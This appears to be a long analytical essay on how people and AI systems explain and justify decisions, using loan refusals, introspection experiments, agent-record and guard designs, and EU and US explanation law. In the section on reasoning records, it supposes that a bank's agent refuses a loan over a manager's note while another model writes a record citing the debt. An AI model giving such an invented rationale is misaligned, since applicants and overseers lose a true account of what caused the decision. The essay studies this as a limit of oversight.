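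People seem to judge machines more strictly. Knoks and Slavkovik observe that if someone serves a vegan lunch and says they thought it was right, guests may readily accept this, but they would be less willing to accept the same explanation from a machine.

### How well people know their own reasons

In 1977, the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson reported several experiments in which people misjudged what had influenced them. In one, interviewers in a shop showed passers-by four pairs of nylon stockings and asked which was the best quality, and why. The pairs were identical, but the 52 participants chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left pair. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

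In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon". When the researchers later asked for the name of a detergent, students who had learned that pair were more likely to answer "Tide". On average, such pairs raised the frequency of the expected answers from 10 to 20 per cent. Most students could still remember the pairs but gave other reasons for their answers, such as that their mother used Tide. When asked specifically about the pairs, about a third accepted that they had probably been influenced. But for some words, far more students reported an influence than the pairs could have affected, so even the correct reports may have been guesses.

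These experiments resemble the tests that plant a hint in a language model's prompt. Nisbett and Wilson describe an older example, in which Maier asked people to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart to hold at once. Many thought of swinging one like a pendulum soon after Maier casually set a cord in motion, but fewer than a third mentioned this hint, even after persistent questioning. Some participants had also seen a useless hint, and all of them credited that one instead.

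In 2005, Johansson and colleagues asked people to explain choices they hadn't made. Participants looked at two photographs and chose the more attractive face. In some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Participants pointed out only 13 per cent of the swaps, according to *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025). In most of the other cases, they seemed to accept the photograph as their choice and gave reasons for it. A computerised version in Singapore, *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, found a similar rate of 16.9 per cent.

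Later work suggests that people know more about their choices than these results imply. Grassi and colleagues tested 64 people on a computer and measured their pupils, which widen with surprise. Their pupils widened after swaps whether or not they said anything, and many had apparently noticed swaps without mentioning them. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, adolescents reported about 10 per cent of swaps at the time but about 55 per cent when asked afterwards.

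After learning about a swap, some participants may have claimed to have noticed it when they hadn't, and a person's pupils might respond to a swap the person hasn't consciously noticed. But if people did notice and stayed quiet, the experiments are weaker evidence that people don't know what they chose. The experiments would still show that people sometimes give insincere reasons to avoid an awkward conversation.

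*Stranger than Fiction* suggests another interpretation of the stockings experiment, in which the position of the right-hand pair might have made it look brighter or softer. If so, a woman who said she chose it because it was the brightest would be wrong about the stockings but right about her reason. The position would be an explanatory reason for her choice, and the supposed brightness would be her motivating reason, as in Parfit's example of jumping into the canal.

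Nisbett and Wilson limited their own claim too. They looked for situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so their results don't show how often people misreport their reasons in everyday life. Their predictions about what would influence the participants were no better than the participants' reports. As *Testing the construct validity of competing measurement approaches to probed mind-wandering reports* points out, they also thought people know more than observers do about their own attention, sensations, feelings and plans.

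People also seem to have some insight into how they make ordinary choices. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, people choosing things such as homes to rent were more accurate than observers at describing how they had decided. But the observers were also fairly accurate, and the participants may have inferred some of their answers from what they knew about their own tastes. A loan officer can therefore probably tell that she paid attention to an applicant's debt, but she may not realise that she was stricter because the previous file was so good.

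### Peters's reply

Peters accepts that people often misreport the causes of their decisions, but argues that a stated reason can also work as a commitment. When the officer says she refused a loan because of the debt, other people expect her to count debt against future applicants too, and may criticise her if she doesn't. So she tends to adjust her later decisions to fit what she said. Even if the debt had little to do with the first refusal, it can become one of her real reasons for later ones. Philosophers call this *mindshaping*, because describing one's own mind helps to shape it.

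Some follow-up experiments support this. People who had explained why they chose a face they hadn't chosen tended to pick that face when they saw the pair again. In a study by Strandberg and colleagues, participants rated a political statement and then received false feedback that they had supported the opposite one. Many didn't notice, and their attitudes were still changed a week later, especially if they had given reasons. However, the researchers in Singapore found that changes in people's preferences for faces lasted only minutes. A commitment may last longer when people care about the subject or expect others to hold them to it.

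Peters also notes that people don't often accuse one another of inconsistency, and infers that they mostly keep to their stated reasons. This is weaker evidence in lending, because applicants don't see one another's files and may have no way of noticing inconsistency. Peters expects self-regulation to work best where other people check decisions, as in medicine and the courts.

Tools that explain black-box models have no such effect on the models. In one of Peters's examples, a model uses ethnicity to predict whether a prisoner will reoffend, but an explanation tool gives age as the reason because the two are correlated. The explanation will stay wrong until a programmer notices, but a parole officer who gave age as the reason might start to rely on age in later cases. Engineers could make a model follow its simplified explanations, but it would lose whatever accuracy its complexity had added.

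Peters worries that people will trust these tools too much. When a doctor gives a reason for prescribing a drug, patients assume she will treat similar cases the same way, which is part of why they trust her. A tool that gives explanations in the same form may get the same trust without earning it.

Peters doesn't claim that people are more transparent than AI systems overall, and knew of no study comparing how well the two kinds of explanation predict later decisions. People can fail to keep to their reasons through weakness of will, or learn prejudices that they apply without thinking. A commitment also can't change the cause of a past decision. If the officer refused the applicant because of his accent but wrote that it was because of his debt, her letter is false, even if writing it makes her fairer to the next person.

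### The next applicant

Suppose the officer refuses the applicant because £21,000 is too much debt for someone earning £28,000. A week later, she gets an application from someone with the same income and £22,000 of debt. She likes this applicant and wants to approve the loan. To be consistent with her letter, she has to refuse, find a relevant difference between the applicants (such as a guarantor), or admit that she was wrong and reopen the first file. If she approves the loan without doing either of the last two, a colleague who has read both files can ask her to explain herself.

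Now suppose a model makes both decisions. For the first applicant, an attribution tool gives debt the highest score. The second applicant has lived at the same address for much longer, so the model estimates a risk of 19 per cent and the bank lends the money. This time the tool gives the address the highest score. Neither calculation contains a mistake. The first explanation wasn't an input to the second decision, so deleting that explanation wouldn't have changed the decision.

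The model may still be more consistent than the officer, since it treats identical files identically and she might not when she is tired. The points system, for example, counts debt in the same way for everyone, so a letter about debt is a good guide to how the bank will treat the next person. But this is because of how the model works, and sending the letter does nothing to keep the model working that way, whereas the officer's letter can affect what she does next.

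The bank can make the commitment instead. Its employees could compare the model's decisions with the reasons given in the bank's letters, and override or retrain the model when the two conflict. Peters's argument doesn't cover such combinations of people and machines. In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and Flenady (2025) argue that a machine's assertions can justify a belief or action only if one or more people accept responsibility for them. On that view, the applicant should want to know which employee accepts responsibility for the letter.

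Software could hold a language-model agent to its stated reasons more directly, by feeding its earlier text back into its input. If the prompt for the second file includes the agent's reason for refusing the first applicant, the agent may treat the two applicants alike. An engineer could check whether the reason has this effect by changing it and running the second case again. Feeding the reason back differs from training a model to explain itself accurately, which mainly changes the explanation to fit the behaviour.

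Repeating an earlier reason might not be enough for a commitment. *Meta Reflection, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI* proposes that a system has a normative commitment if it can still perform as well as possible when the constraints on it change. Suppose the bank decides that student loans no longer count as debt. An agent that kept refusing graduates because it had refused them before would be following precedent without adapting to the new rule.

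### Requiring a record before an action

Software can also make an agent give a reason before it acts. *TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026), unrelated to the earlier auditing tool of the same name, proposes a standard form for recording an agent's reasoning. Its central rule is "no durable state change without a TRACE record", so an agent can't save a memory, proceed with a plan or update an obligation until a record of the reasoning exists. An ordinary event log could show that the agent had sent a refusal letter. Under this rule, the software would block the letter until it had a record of the case for sending it.

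The record includes the claim, the type of reasoning it needs, the evidence for it, possible objections, any missing evidence and a verdict. The software rejects any record that doesn't have the required form. Nobody can edit a stored record, so corrections have to be new entries linked to the old one. A separate part of the system, such as the program that approves plans, then reads the record and decides whether to act. It must not treat an incomplete or unreadable record as approval. It can require more evidence than the verdict does or pass the case to a person, and it must add its own decision to the record.

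Chang and Chang illustrate this with an imaginary flood rescue. A predictive model predicts with high confidence that a plan will succeed, but other scores show that the prediction has little support and that conditions are unfamiliar. The system defers the decision and seeks more information. After a drone observation, it revises the record and approves a different part of the plan. Chang and Chang leave testing the whole system to future work, so nobody yet knows whether these records improve decisions.

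The rule prevents the agent from acting without a record, but it doesn't guarantee that the reasons in the record led to the agent's choice, because any program can write the record. Suppose the bank's agent decides to refuse an applicant because of the branch manager's note, and another language model then writes a record that gives the applicant's debt as the reason. If the record is in the right form and the evidence about the debt is good, the refusal letter can go out. The record would have influenced the outcome only in that a bad one could have stopped the letter.

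Chang and Chang discuss a related objection, that their method uses language models to write parts of the record even though they argue that language models don't really reason. They reply that the models only propose entries, which other parts of the system can check. This is a reasonable answer for claims with independent evidence, such as the size of the debt, but less helpful for a claim about why the agent wanted to refuse. Their argument that language models don't reason relies partly on how the models are trained, which comes close to the redescription fallacy discussed earlier. However, records could be useful even if the models do reason.

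### Agents that use explicit reasons

Some researchers want reasons to control an agent's actions from the start. Knoks and Slavkovik mention Faroldi's *Reasons-based artificial agents* as a machine ethics approach that uses normative reasons. In *Acting for the Right Reasons*, Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024) propose a filter that restricts a learning agent to permissible actions and improves through human feedback on individual cases. In *Causal Anticipation for Reason-Based AI Alignment*, Muskalla (2025) calls the general aim "reason alignment", meaning that an agent should do the right thing in permissible ways and for the right reasons.

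*Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) describes a more detailed design, GRACE, which separates what an agent may do from what would best achieve its goal. A *moral module* uses explicit rules to determine which types of action are permissible. A *decision-making module*, which can be a black box such as a language model, proposes a specific action of one of these types. A *guard* then checks the proposal and blocks it if it isn't of a permissible type.

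Each rule connects a type of fact with a type of action that it favours, and some rules have priority over others. Jahn and colleagues use the example of an AI therapist, which might have these rules:

1. If information is private, protect it.
2. If the patient expresses a wish, follow it.
3. If harm is foreseeable, report it.

At first the therapist has only rules 1 and 2, with rule 2 taking priority. A patient writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. The patient's location is private, so rule 1 applies and the therapist does nothing. A human adviser then tells the system that it should have reported the danger, because harm was foreseeable. The moral module adds rule 3 and gives it priority over rule 1.

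Suppose the patient had also asked the therapist not to intervene. Rules 2 and 3 now conflict, and neither has priority, so the moral module permits both actions. The decision-making module has to choose between them, perhaps by estimating how likely the patient is to come to harm. If it chooses to report the danger by phone, the guard can check that the number belongs to an emergency service.

Unlike a post-hoc explanation, these rules help to produce the behaviour they explain. If GRACE made lending decisions, one of its rules could be to refuse applicants whose debt is high for their income, unless they have a guarantor. The same rule would apply to the next applicant, and if an adviser corrected it after a complaint, the correction would apply to later cases. Peters found that explanation tools lack this kind of feedback. But the guard makes the agent keep to the rules whether or not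 the agent itself treats them as reasons. Jahn and colleagues avoid claiming that such a system is a moral agent.

The rules may explain only part of a decision. If they allow the agent either to refuse an applicant or to pass the file to an employee, the decision-making module could choose refusal because of the applicant's postcode, and the record of the rules would not show this. The rules also depend on correct information. If a neural network misreads a bank statement and reports a high debt, the moral module will apply the right rule to a false figure. The guard may also be unreliable, since it can be hard to predict whether a specific action will turn out to be of a permitted type.

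Jahn and colleagues report that two early implementations, one using reinforcement learning and the other a language model, show that the approach is feasible. They have not yet measured how reliably the full design follows its rules, how much worse the agent becomes at its task, or how well it learns from real human advisers.

### What an advance record can establish

Suppose the bank's agent records its reason at 14:01 and sends the refusal at 14:02. If the log is secure, the bank can prove that it didn't invent the reason after the applicant complained. It can also show what evidence it had at the time, whereas an employee who reconstructs the reason a month later might cite a missed payment that the bank discovered only after the refusal. Because the bank recorded the reason before it knew who would apply next, an auditor can check whether the bank kept to it in later cases.

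The agent might have refused no matter what reason it wrote at 14:01. An engineer can test this by replaying the case up to that point, changing the recorded reason from "the debt is too high" to "the debt is affordable", and letting the agent continue. If it sends the same refusal, the original reason probably made little difference. Changing an explanation written after the refusal can't test this, because the bank has already sent the letter.

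## Explaining a decision and justifying it

If a replay shows that the agent's recorded reason made a difference to the refusal, the bank knows much about why it refused the loan, but not whether it should have. An explanation describes what led to a decision, while a justification gives normative reasons showing that the decision is right, lawful or acceptable.

*Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference between explaining and justifying a decision with a refused loan. A bank that tells an applicant their income was too low to cover the monthly instalments has explained the refusal. The applicant may still ask who decided how much income is enough, and why anyone should accept that figure. To justify the refusal, the bank could answer that the figure protects people from debts they can't afford, and that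 it comes from repayment statistics and regulators' guidelines.

The argument that technical records can't settle whether a decision was justified has three premises:

1. A technical record says what a system did and on what inputs.
2. Two decisions can match in every recorded respect while one is right and the other wrong.
3. If two decisions match in every recorded respect but differ in some other way, the record doesn't settle that other matter.

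The last premise is ordinary logic. Two people can have the same date of birth and different heights, so date of birth doesn't determine height. The argument therefore depends mainly on whether one of two matching decisions can be right and the other wrong.

### Two lenders with identical logs

Suppose two lenders in different countries, Harbour and Valley, have bought the same credit model, and both refuse anyone whose estimated risk is 20 per cent or more. Each receives an application with the same details as the one at the original bank. The model estimates the risk at 34 per cent both times, so both lenders refuse. Their logs, attribution scores (if the engineers use the same reference population), sufficient reasons and causes inside the network are all identical, because these depend only on the model and its inputs.

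Harbour lends in the country that supplied the training data. About 34 in every 100 applicants there with files like this one fail to repay. They mostly owe the money on credit cards, and the law allows lenders to take that into account.

In Valley's country, people with such files mostly have student loans, which the government collects through the tax system and only from those who earn enough. Just 12 in 100 would fail to repay Valley. The law there also forbids lenders from counting student debt against an applicant.

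Harbour has a sound and lawful ground for its refusal. Valley broke the law by counting student debt. Its estimate was also 22 percentage points too high, and by its own policy it should have lent the money. Either fault alone would make Valley's refusal wrong.

This case is invented, so it shows that a record of a decision can fail to justify it, but not how often that happens. Something similar has happened in American health care. In 2019, Obermeyer and colleagues studied software that health systems used to decide which patients should get extra help. The software predicted patients' medical costs, and its predictions were accurate. But Black patients were much sicker than white patients with the same score, because the health system spent less on them. Even a perfect explanation of how the software predicted costs would not settle whether it chose the right patients, because that depends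 on whether help should go to the most expensive patients, the sickest or those who would benefit most.

### Adding policies, tests and approvals

An engineer might object that these logs contain too little. If they also included each lender's policies, validation studies and approvals, an auditor could tell Harbour and Valley apart. Valley would have no study of its own borrowers, or one with poor results, and its legal advice would mention student debt.

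This is a good reason to keep such documents. But a policy or a signed approval is evidence that someone held a reason, not that the reason was good. The two lenders' wider records could also match. Suppose both tested the model on their own borrowers three years ago, with the same good results, and Valley's government moved student loans into the tax system a year later. Valley's study would now be out of date, even though it would look as convincing as Harbour's.

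Solozobov (2026), in *Decision Evidence Maturity Model for Agentic AI*, describes a related mistake, the "container fallacy" of assuming that having a store of evidence is enough for an audit. The stored evidence is often not enough to answer an outsider's specific question about a specific decision. Solozobov's method grades the evidence separately for each property of the decision, which could reveal that a validation study was missing. Like Azarang's test of whether the evidence was enough to license a release, the method still requires someone to decide what the evidence should establish.

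The engineer could also imagine a record of every fact in the world. The argument from matching records would then fail, because most philosophers accept that two decisions can't differ in being right unless they also differ in some other fact. No bank could keep such a record. Even if one did, the record would list how much the bank might lose on the loan and how a refusal might harm the applicant, and someone would still have to judge which mattered more. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) argue that the facts on which developers can train a model don't determine which ethical principle to adopt. Counting opinions doesn't determine this either, since slavery was wrong however many people supported it.

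A record can contain a justification for a decision, such as an argument in the bank's policy document for the 20 per cent limit. But the bank could store a bad argument in the same format and with the same signatures as a good one, so a reader still has to judge whether the argument is sound.

### Reliability as a justification

Some philosophers think a system's reliability is justification enough. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, describes several versions of this view before arguing against it. Durán and Jongsma hold that doctors are justified in trusting a chemotherapy dose from a reliable system. London points out that medicine has often relied on treatments without knowing why they work, and that choosing a less accurate system because it is explainable could leave diseases undiagnosed. Krishnan says developers can detect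 discrimination from the pattern of outcomes, without explaining the model.

Buijsman compares these views to what the philosopher John Rawls called imperfect procedural justice. A fair trial sometimes convicts an innocent person, but the verdict can still be justified if the court consistently followed a procedure that gets the right result often enough.

This is a strong argument in Harbour's case. If the model has predicted repayment well among Harbour's borrowers, Harbour has good reason to believe the 34 per cent figure. Valley has no such reason, although it runs the same model. Reliability depends on who the model is used on and what it is used for, so the log of a decision can't establish it. Durán and Jongsma's definition partly allows for this. It would exclude software that rated people's criminality from their faces, even if the software did well in tests, because experts know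 that facial structure isn't a reliable sign of criminality.

Reliability also can't tell a lender where to set its limit. Suppose a lender earns £1,500 when a borrower repays a £10,000 loan and loses an average of £6,000 when a borrower doesn't. If the chance of failure is *p*, the average gain from lending is

(1 − *p*) × £1,500 − *p* × £6,000

This is zero when *p* is 0.2, which gives the lender a reason for the 20 per cent limit. At 34 per cent, Harbour would lose an average of £1,050 per loan. At the true figure of 12 per cent, Valley would gain an average of £600. But even if Harbour's estimates are perfect, 66 of every 100 people it refuses at 34 per cent would have repaid, and the formula ignores how being refused harms them. A public lender set up to help people into work might reasonably accept some losses and choose a higher limit. Testing the model's accuracy wouldn't show which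 limit was right.

Buijsman argues that even someone who cares only about outcomes should look beyond the model's accuracy, because in high-stakes settings a person usually makes the final decision. In a 2023 experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, people trying to spot deceptive hotel reviews were right 55.5 per cent of the time on their own and 53.9 per cent with advice from a system that was 86 per cent accurate. When they disagreed with the system, they kept their own answer 72 per cent of the time. Dell'Acqua found the opposite problem in a 2022 study of 181 recruiters, where those with an 85 per cent accurate assistant did worse than those with a 75 per cent accurate one, apparently because they made less effort.

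It is less clear that explanations would fix this. Buijsman acknowledges that feature scores and counterfactuals have made little or no difference in several experiments, though explanations designed to make the system's answers easier to check have reduced over-reliance. These findings support developing better explanations more than using the ones banks have now.

### Explanations as evidence

Explanations can still help people judge whether a decision was justified, and Zerilli notes that most researchers in explainable AI want them for this reason. A loan applicant who learns that the bank refused them because of their postcode has grounds for a complaint that they might not otherwise have discovered. In *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, Selbst and Barocas (2018) argue that explanations are necessary but not sufficient for evaluating whether decisions are justified. Since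 evidence can be relevant to a question without settling it, the argument about matching records is consistent with their view.

Selbst and Barocas conclude that people usually rely on intuition to get from a description of a model to a judgment of it. For example, someone who reads that a postcode raised a loan applicant's estimated risk assumes, without saying so, that lenders shouldn't hold an address against anyone.

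Intuition works well enough for judging patterns that are obviously reasonable or obviously outrageous, but some patterns are just strange. Suppose a model predicts a higher risk of default for people who type their names in capital letters, and these people do repay less often. Anyone can understand that explanation, but few would know whether the bank ought to use the pattern. Selbst and Barocas call such models nonintuitive, which is a different problem from being too complicated to understand. They point out that machine learning is most valuable when it finds true patterns that people would never have imagined, which are also the patterns people are least able to judge by intuition.

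Selbst and Barocas suggest looking at how developers built the model, including which alternatives they considered and what constraints they faced. If the developers had found that capital letters mostly identified people with poor eyesight, and had used the pattern anyway, their notes would be strong evidence against using it. They also think that documents showing careful thought can sometimes justify a model when intuition gives no answer. This seems right as a defence of the developers, but careful people make mistakes, and the applicant may still have received the wrong decision.

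Buijsman gives another reason for wanting explanations. An applicant who knows which data the bank used can correct a wrong figure, but has to know something about the reasoning to argue that the bank gave the debt too much weight.

Several philosophers Buijsman discusses would want explanations even if explanations had no effect on outcomes. Vredenburgh argues that people need them to represent their own interests and hold decision-makers to account. Vaassen argues that people need them to shape their lives according to their own goals. Lazar argues that power over others is legitimate only if those subject to it can get an explanation. On these views, the bank could owe the applicant an explanation even when the refusal was fully justified. Buijsman accepts that publishing a system's goals, error rates and biases would meet part of this demand, but it wouldn't help someone challenge an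 individual decision.

### Whether justification is enough

Babic and colleagues treat justification as more important than explanation. They imagine a simple, transparent algorithm for allocating donated organs that uses accepted medical factors but also disadvantages patients who drive red sports cars. Understanding this algorithm makes people trust it less. By contrast, researchers don't fully understand how paracetamol relieves pain, but people trust it because they trust the trials and institutions behind it.

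Babic and colleagues compare justifying an AI decision to an appeal in an American court. The appeal judges ask whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound. They don't usually ask what actually motivated the trial judge, who may be a former prosecutor sympathetic to the police. Babic and colleagues recognise exceptions, such as a judge who took a bribe.

The bribe is a bigger problem for the comparison than they suggest. It is part of how the judge reached the decision, and it can make the decision improper even if the written opinion is excellent. A refusal caused by the applicant's race may be wrong in the same way, even if the applicant's debts would have justified a refusal. In such cases, nobody can tell whether the decision was justified without knowing something about its causes.

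Some philosophers go further than Babic and colleagues and argue that a justifiable system doesn't need to be transparent at all. One of their examples is a man with advanced cancer who cares more about enjoying food with his community than about living a little longer. Software recommends palliative care instead of chemotherapy, partly because of his ethnic group, which is correlated with several facts that make this the better choice for him. If he learned only what had influenced the software, he might reject the right treatment. He would be better off hearing that chemotherapy would probably spoil his enjoyment of food, even if the software had never considered that. On this view, a second AI system could write the justification afterwards for a doctor to check. Babic and colleagues see moral reasoning as a human task, so they doubt that machines should write justifications.

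The view that transparency is unnecessary is harder to defend for lending. Suppose a model refuses white applicants who owe more than £20,000 and Black applicants who owe more than £15,000. A second system explains each refusal in a letter saying that the applicant's debt was too high. Either limit might be reasonable if the bank applied it to everyone, so no single letter looks wrong. Defenders reply that an auditor could find the inconsistency by comparing the letters with the bank's other decisions, without examining the model.

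That would work once enough people with debts between £15,000 and £20,000 had applied. But an engineer could change the applicant's race in a test file and find the problem before any of them applied. Defenders also expect an employee to notice when the model's advice departs from the bank's stated limit, but the experiments with recruiters suggest that employees can't be relied on to do so.

Buijsman suggests using opaque systems only where a person can explain the final decision without referring to them. In one example, an insurer's software pays claims with high scores. An employee examines the rest without help from the software, so the employee can give reasons for any rejection. In another, a system suggests which tests a doctor should order for a patient who may have sepsis, and the doctor diagnoses the patient from the results.

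A bank could similarly automate approvals and leave every refusal to an officer. The officer would have her own reasons and could defend them, although she might misreport what had influenced her. She might also be biased against the applications she received, because she would know the software had declined to approve them.

### Reasons that the applicant could accept

For Tajouri and colleagues, a justification has to give the affected person reasons that they could find reasonable, even if they dislike the result. They distinguish four models, based largely on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's work on how people act and communicate. Each can serve as an explanation or a justification:

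| Model | As an explanation | As a justification |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technical | How the system reached its result | The system meets scientific and technical standards |
| Norm-oriented | Which laws or moral rules the designers followed | The decision complies with a rule, even one the designers never considered |
| Expressive | Which values the designers built in | The decision fits values that the recipient shares |
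| Communicative | A dialogue that helps the recipient understand | A dialogue about whether the decision is legitimate |

They apply these models to university admissions in France. Since 2018, school-leavers have applied through Parcoursup, a national platform that matches them with courses. Universities set their own criteria, and some rank applicants by hand while others use local algorithms. The regional authorities receive around 23,000 appeals a year, and a single department can receive 500 to 1,000 requests or complaints. Some universities respond with standard letters.

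Officials' replies to rejected applicants mostly fail to justify the rejections. Officials can describe the matching algorithm, but applicants want to know which courses they should have applied for. Officials can also say that the system is legal, but applicants rarely dispute that. Applicants believe that good students deserve a place on the course they want, which the law doesn't promise. They and their parents also complain that they can't speak to anyone who made the decision.

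The stated reason may also hide the real one. According to research that Tajouri and colleagues cite, the rules for master's courses prohibit selection by grades, but the director of one law course said it selected by grades anyway. As justification for rejections, the platform for these courses recorded that a student's level was "satisfactory", while the successful applicants' level was "excellent".

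Tajouri and colleagues conclude that dialogue is the most promising approach, though they recognise that French universities are short of staff. A department that spent 15 minutes on each of 1,000 replies would need 250 hours. Their case study draws on published research and surveys, so it shows how the framework classifies people's complaints but doesn't test whether dialogue would satisfy them.

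Acceptance is also an unreliable sign that a decision was right. Tajouri and colleagues give the example of a company that hires only people from a wealthy neighbourhood and says it wants to support the local economy. Many people might accept this explanation, although the real aim could be to exclude poorer applicants. A sound justification can also fail to persuade someone who badly wanted the loan. Dialogue is still useful because the applicant may know something the bank doesn't, such as that most of the debt is a student loan.

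### What a bank can write down in advance

Before anyone applies, a bank can write down much of what it would need to justify a refusal. This includes the purpose of its lending, the grounds it will and won't consider, and the calculation behind its limit. It can also record the evidence that its lending model works for its own borrowers, any exceptions (such as for applicants with a guarantor), and who may override the model.

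*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* proposes building this kind of content into the system, using welfare benefits as its example. Experts and legal authorities would put their rules and assumptions into a Bayesian network, a diagram that links variables and uses probabilities to show how they depend on each other. A language model would extract facts from a person's claim, but the network would do the reasoning. Its calculations would always include employment status, income, residency and contribution record. Someone who disagreed with the result could challenge a particular link, but only an authorised institution could approve a change to the network.

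This would make the system's assumptions easier to find and dispute, but they could still be wrong. The proposal also leaves open how to translate ordinary language reliably into the network's variables.

Other parts of a justification need judgement in the individual case, such as deciding whether the case falls under the rule. Valley's policy might say "debt" without mentioning student loans. An officer would then have to ask what the rule was for, and whether it was meant to cover a loan that people repay only when they can afford it.

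Facts that nobody listed can matter too. Suppose the applicant at the original bank has a written job offer at £36,000 a year but needs a car to get to work. Under the points system, the higher income would bring the estimate down to 26 per cent, which is still above the limit. With the profits and losses assumed for Harbour, the bank would lose an average of £450 on such a loan. An officer would have to judge whether the job was a good enough reason to take that risk. The bank could add a rule about job offers, but it might not cover the next applicant, whose offer could depend on passing an exam.

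A result can also raise doubts about the rule. Babic and colleagues imagine a hospital that treats the sickest patients first during a flu outbreak, then finds that it has refused Black patients four times as often as white patients. If the white patients were sicker, the hospital may be able to defend the rule. But if its staff had more trouble recognising illness in Black patients, the hospital wasn't treating the sickest first. It could have planned to check for such differences, but it couldn't have written down in advance what to conclude from them. If it switched to treating the poorest first halfway through the outbreak, it would have to justify the switch as well.

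Babic and colleagues don't think every automated decision needs an individual justification. Justifying each trade in a high-speed financial system would make little sense, but a justification seems particularly important when a hospital allocates scarce treatment. For decisions between these extremes, they suggest people could apply for a justification, much as they can appeal against a court's ruling. Having to write one might also improve the decision, since the decision-maker would have to consider whether they could defend it.

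## What the law requires a person to be told

A bank can choose how fully to justify its lending, but several laws require it to give a refused applicant some information. Most of these duties concern explanatory reasons. The duty on public authorities comes closest to requiring normative reasons.

### Automated decisions under the GDPR

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Its preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Under Article 15(1)(h), a person subject to such a decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". A credit applicant therefore has this right if a bank operating in the EU refuses the application without an employee looking at the file.

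Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation, until the Court of Justice of the European Union settled the matter in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused CK a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found that she wasn't creditworthy. When CK asked how the agency had reached that result, it cited trade secrets and disclosed little. It said it had given some of her socio-demographic data "equal weighting". According to the Vienna court that later heard the case, the score the agency sent her indicated very good credit standing, so the agency seems to have explained a different result from the one that lost her the contract.

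The Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what the agency should disclose. The expert's list included CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. The agency was also to list the scores it had produced under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the information.

The Court of Justice instead held that CK had a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. She had to be able to understand which of her data the agency had used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough on its own. The agency could not refuse to explain the calculation because it was complex. The Court added that the Vienna court could accept information about how far a change in her data would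 have led to a different result.

If a company thinks the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it has to give the information to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the person can see. Austria had a law that generally denied access in such cases, and the Court ruled it incompatible with the GDPR.

The law gives a person a right to explanatory reasons, meaning the reasons why the decision was made. The words "actually applied" rule out a plausible rationale invented afterwards. The explanation must help the person contest the decision, but it doesn't have to show that the decision was right.

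A complete log of the refused loan would therefore not satisfy the Court, for much the same reason that Lucie learned little from SmartCredit's arithmetic. A short letter might satisfy it. Under the points system, the bank could write: "We refuse applicants whose estimated risk is 20 per cent or more. Yours was 34 per cent, based on your income and debt. With a debt below £7,000, you would have got the loan." From the first sentence alone, the applicant would learn the bank's policy but not how it had used their data. The Court didn't discuss attribution scores. A bank could use them to help write such a letter, but some versions give credit to features the model doesn't use, so the bank might misstate which data it had used.

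The GDPR separately entitles people to a copy of their data. An applicant could use that copy to spot a debt figure that a clerk had mistyped.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR right doesn't clearly cover an applicant when an officer makes the real decision with the model's estimate in the file. Article 86 of the EU AI Act is broader in this respect. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those used for credit scoring. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, who must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can then ask the organisation to explain the AI system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

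If an officer made the decision, its main elements presumably include whatever she considered a reason not to lend. Of the duties discussed here, this one could most easily require a motivating reason. If the software decided alone, the bank could give only explanatory reasons, unless the software acted for reasons.

A log could show the system's role, for example by recording whether the officer opened the file before confirming the refusal. Attribution scores or a counterfactual could help identify the main elements of an automated decision, but not the system's role. A general lending policy would show neither without details of the case.

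The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, the date the Act originally set. The regulation that postponed the Act's logging duties delayed only the first three sections of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in a different chapter. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) also reports that the general application date stayed the same.

It is unclear whether anyone can use the Article 86 right to an explanation yet. The rules that classify credit scoring as high-risk are among those postponed to December 2027, so a bank might argue that its model isn't legally a high-risk system until then. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the Act's list of high-risk uses. The amending regulation doesn't settle the point.

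It also exempts operators of high-risk systems already in use when the postponed rules take effect, unless the systems' designs change significantly after that date. Read literally, this could mean that Article 86 does not apply to a private bank for as long as it keeps its present model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

### Principal reasons for refusing credit

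American law is more specific about credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender to give a refused applicant the specific principal reasons, or to tell the applicant that they can ask for them. The lender can't just say that the applicant failed to meet its internal standards or didn't reach the qualifying score. A letter that said only "Your estimated risk was 34 per cent and our limit is 20" would not comply, even if it were true.

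Under the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender that uses a scoring system must give reasons that are factors the system actually scored. It can't leave out a principal reason, even if the applicant might not see why it is relevant. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the period was too short.

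The commentary describes two ways to find the principal reasons. A lender can look for the factors on which the applicant scored worst relative to the average applicant, or relative to people who only just qualified. Under the points system, the refused applicant's debt added 12 points more than average and their income 4 points more. If people who only just qualify owe £12,000 on average and a quarter of them have a low income, the differences are 9 points for debt and 6 for income, so debt ranks first under both methods.

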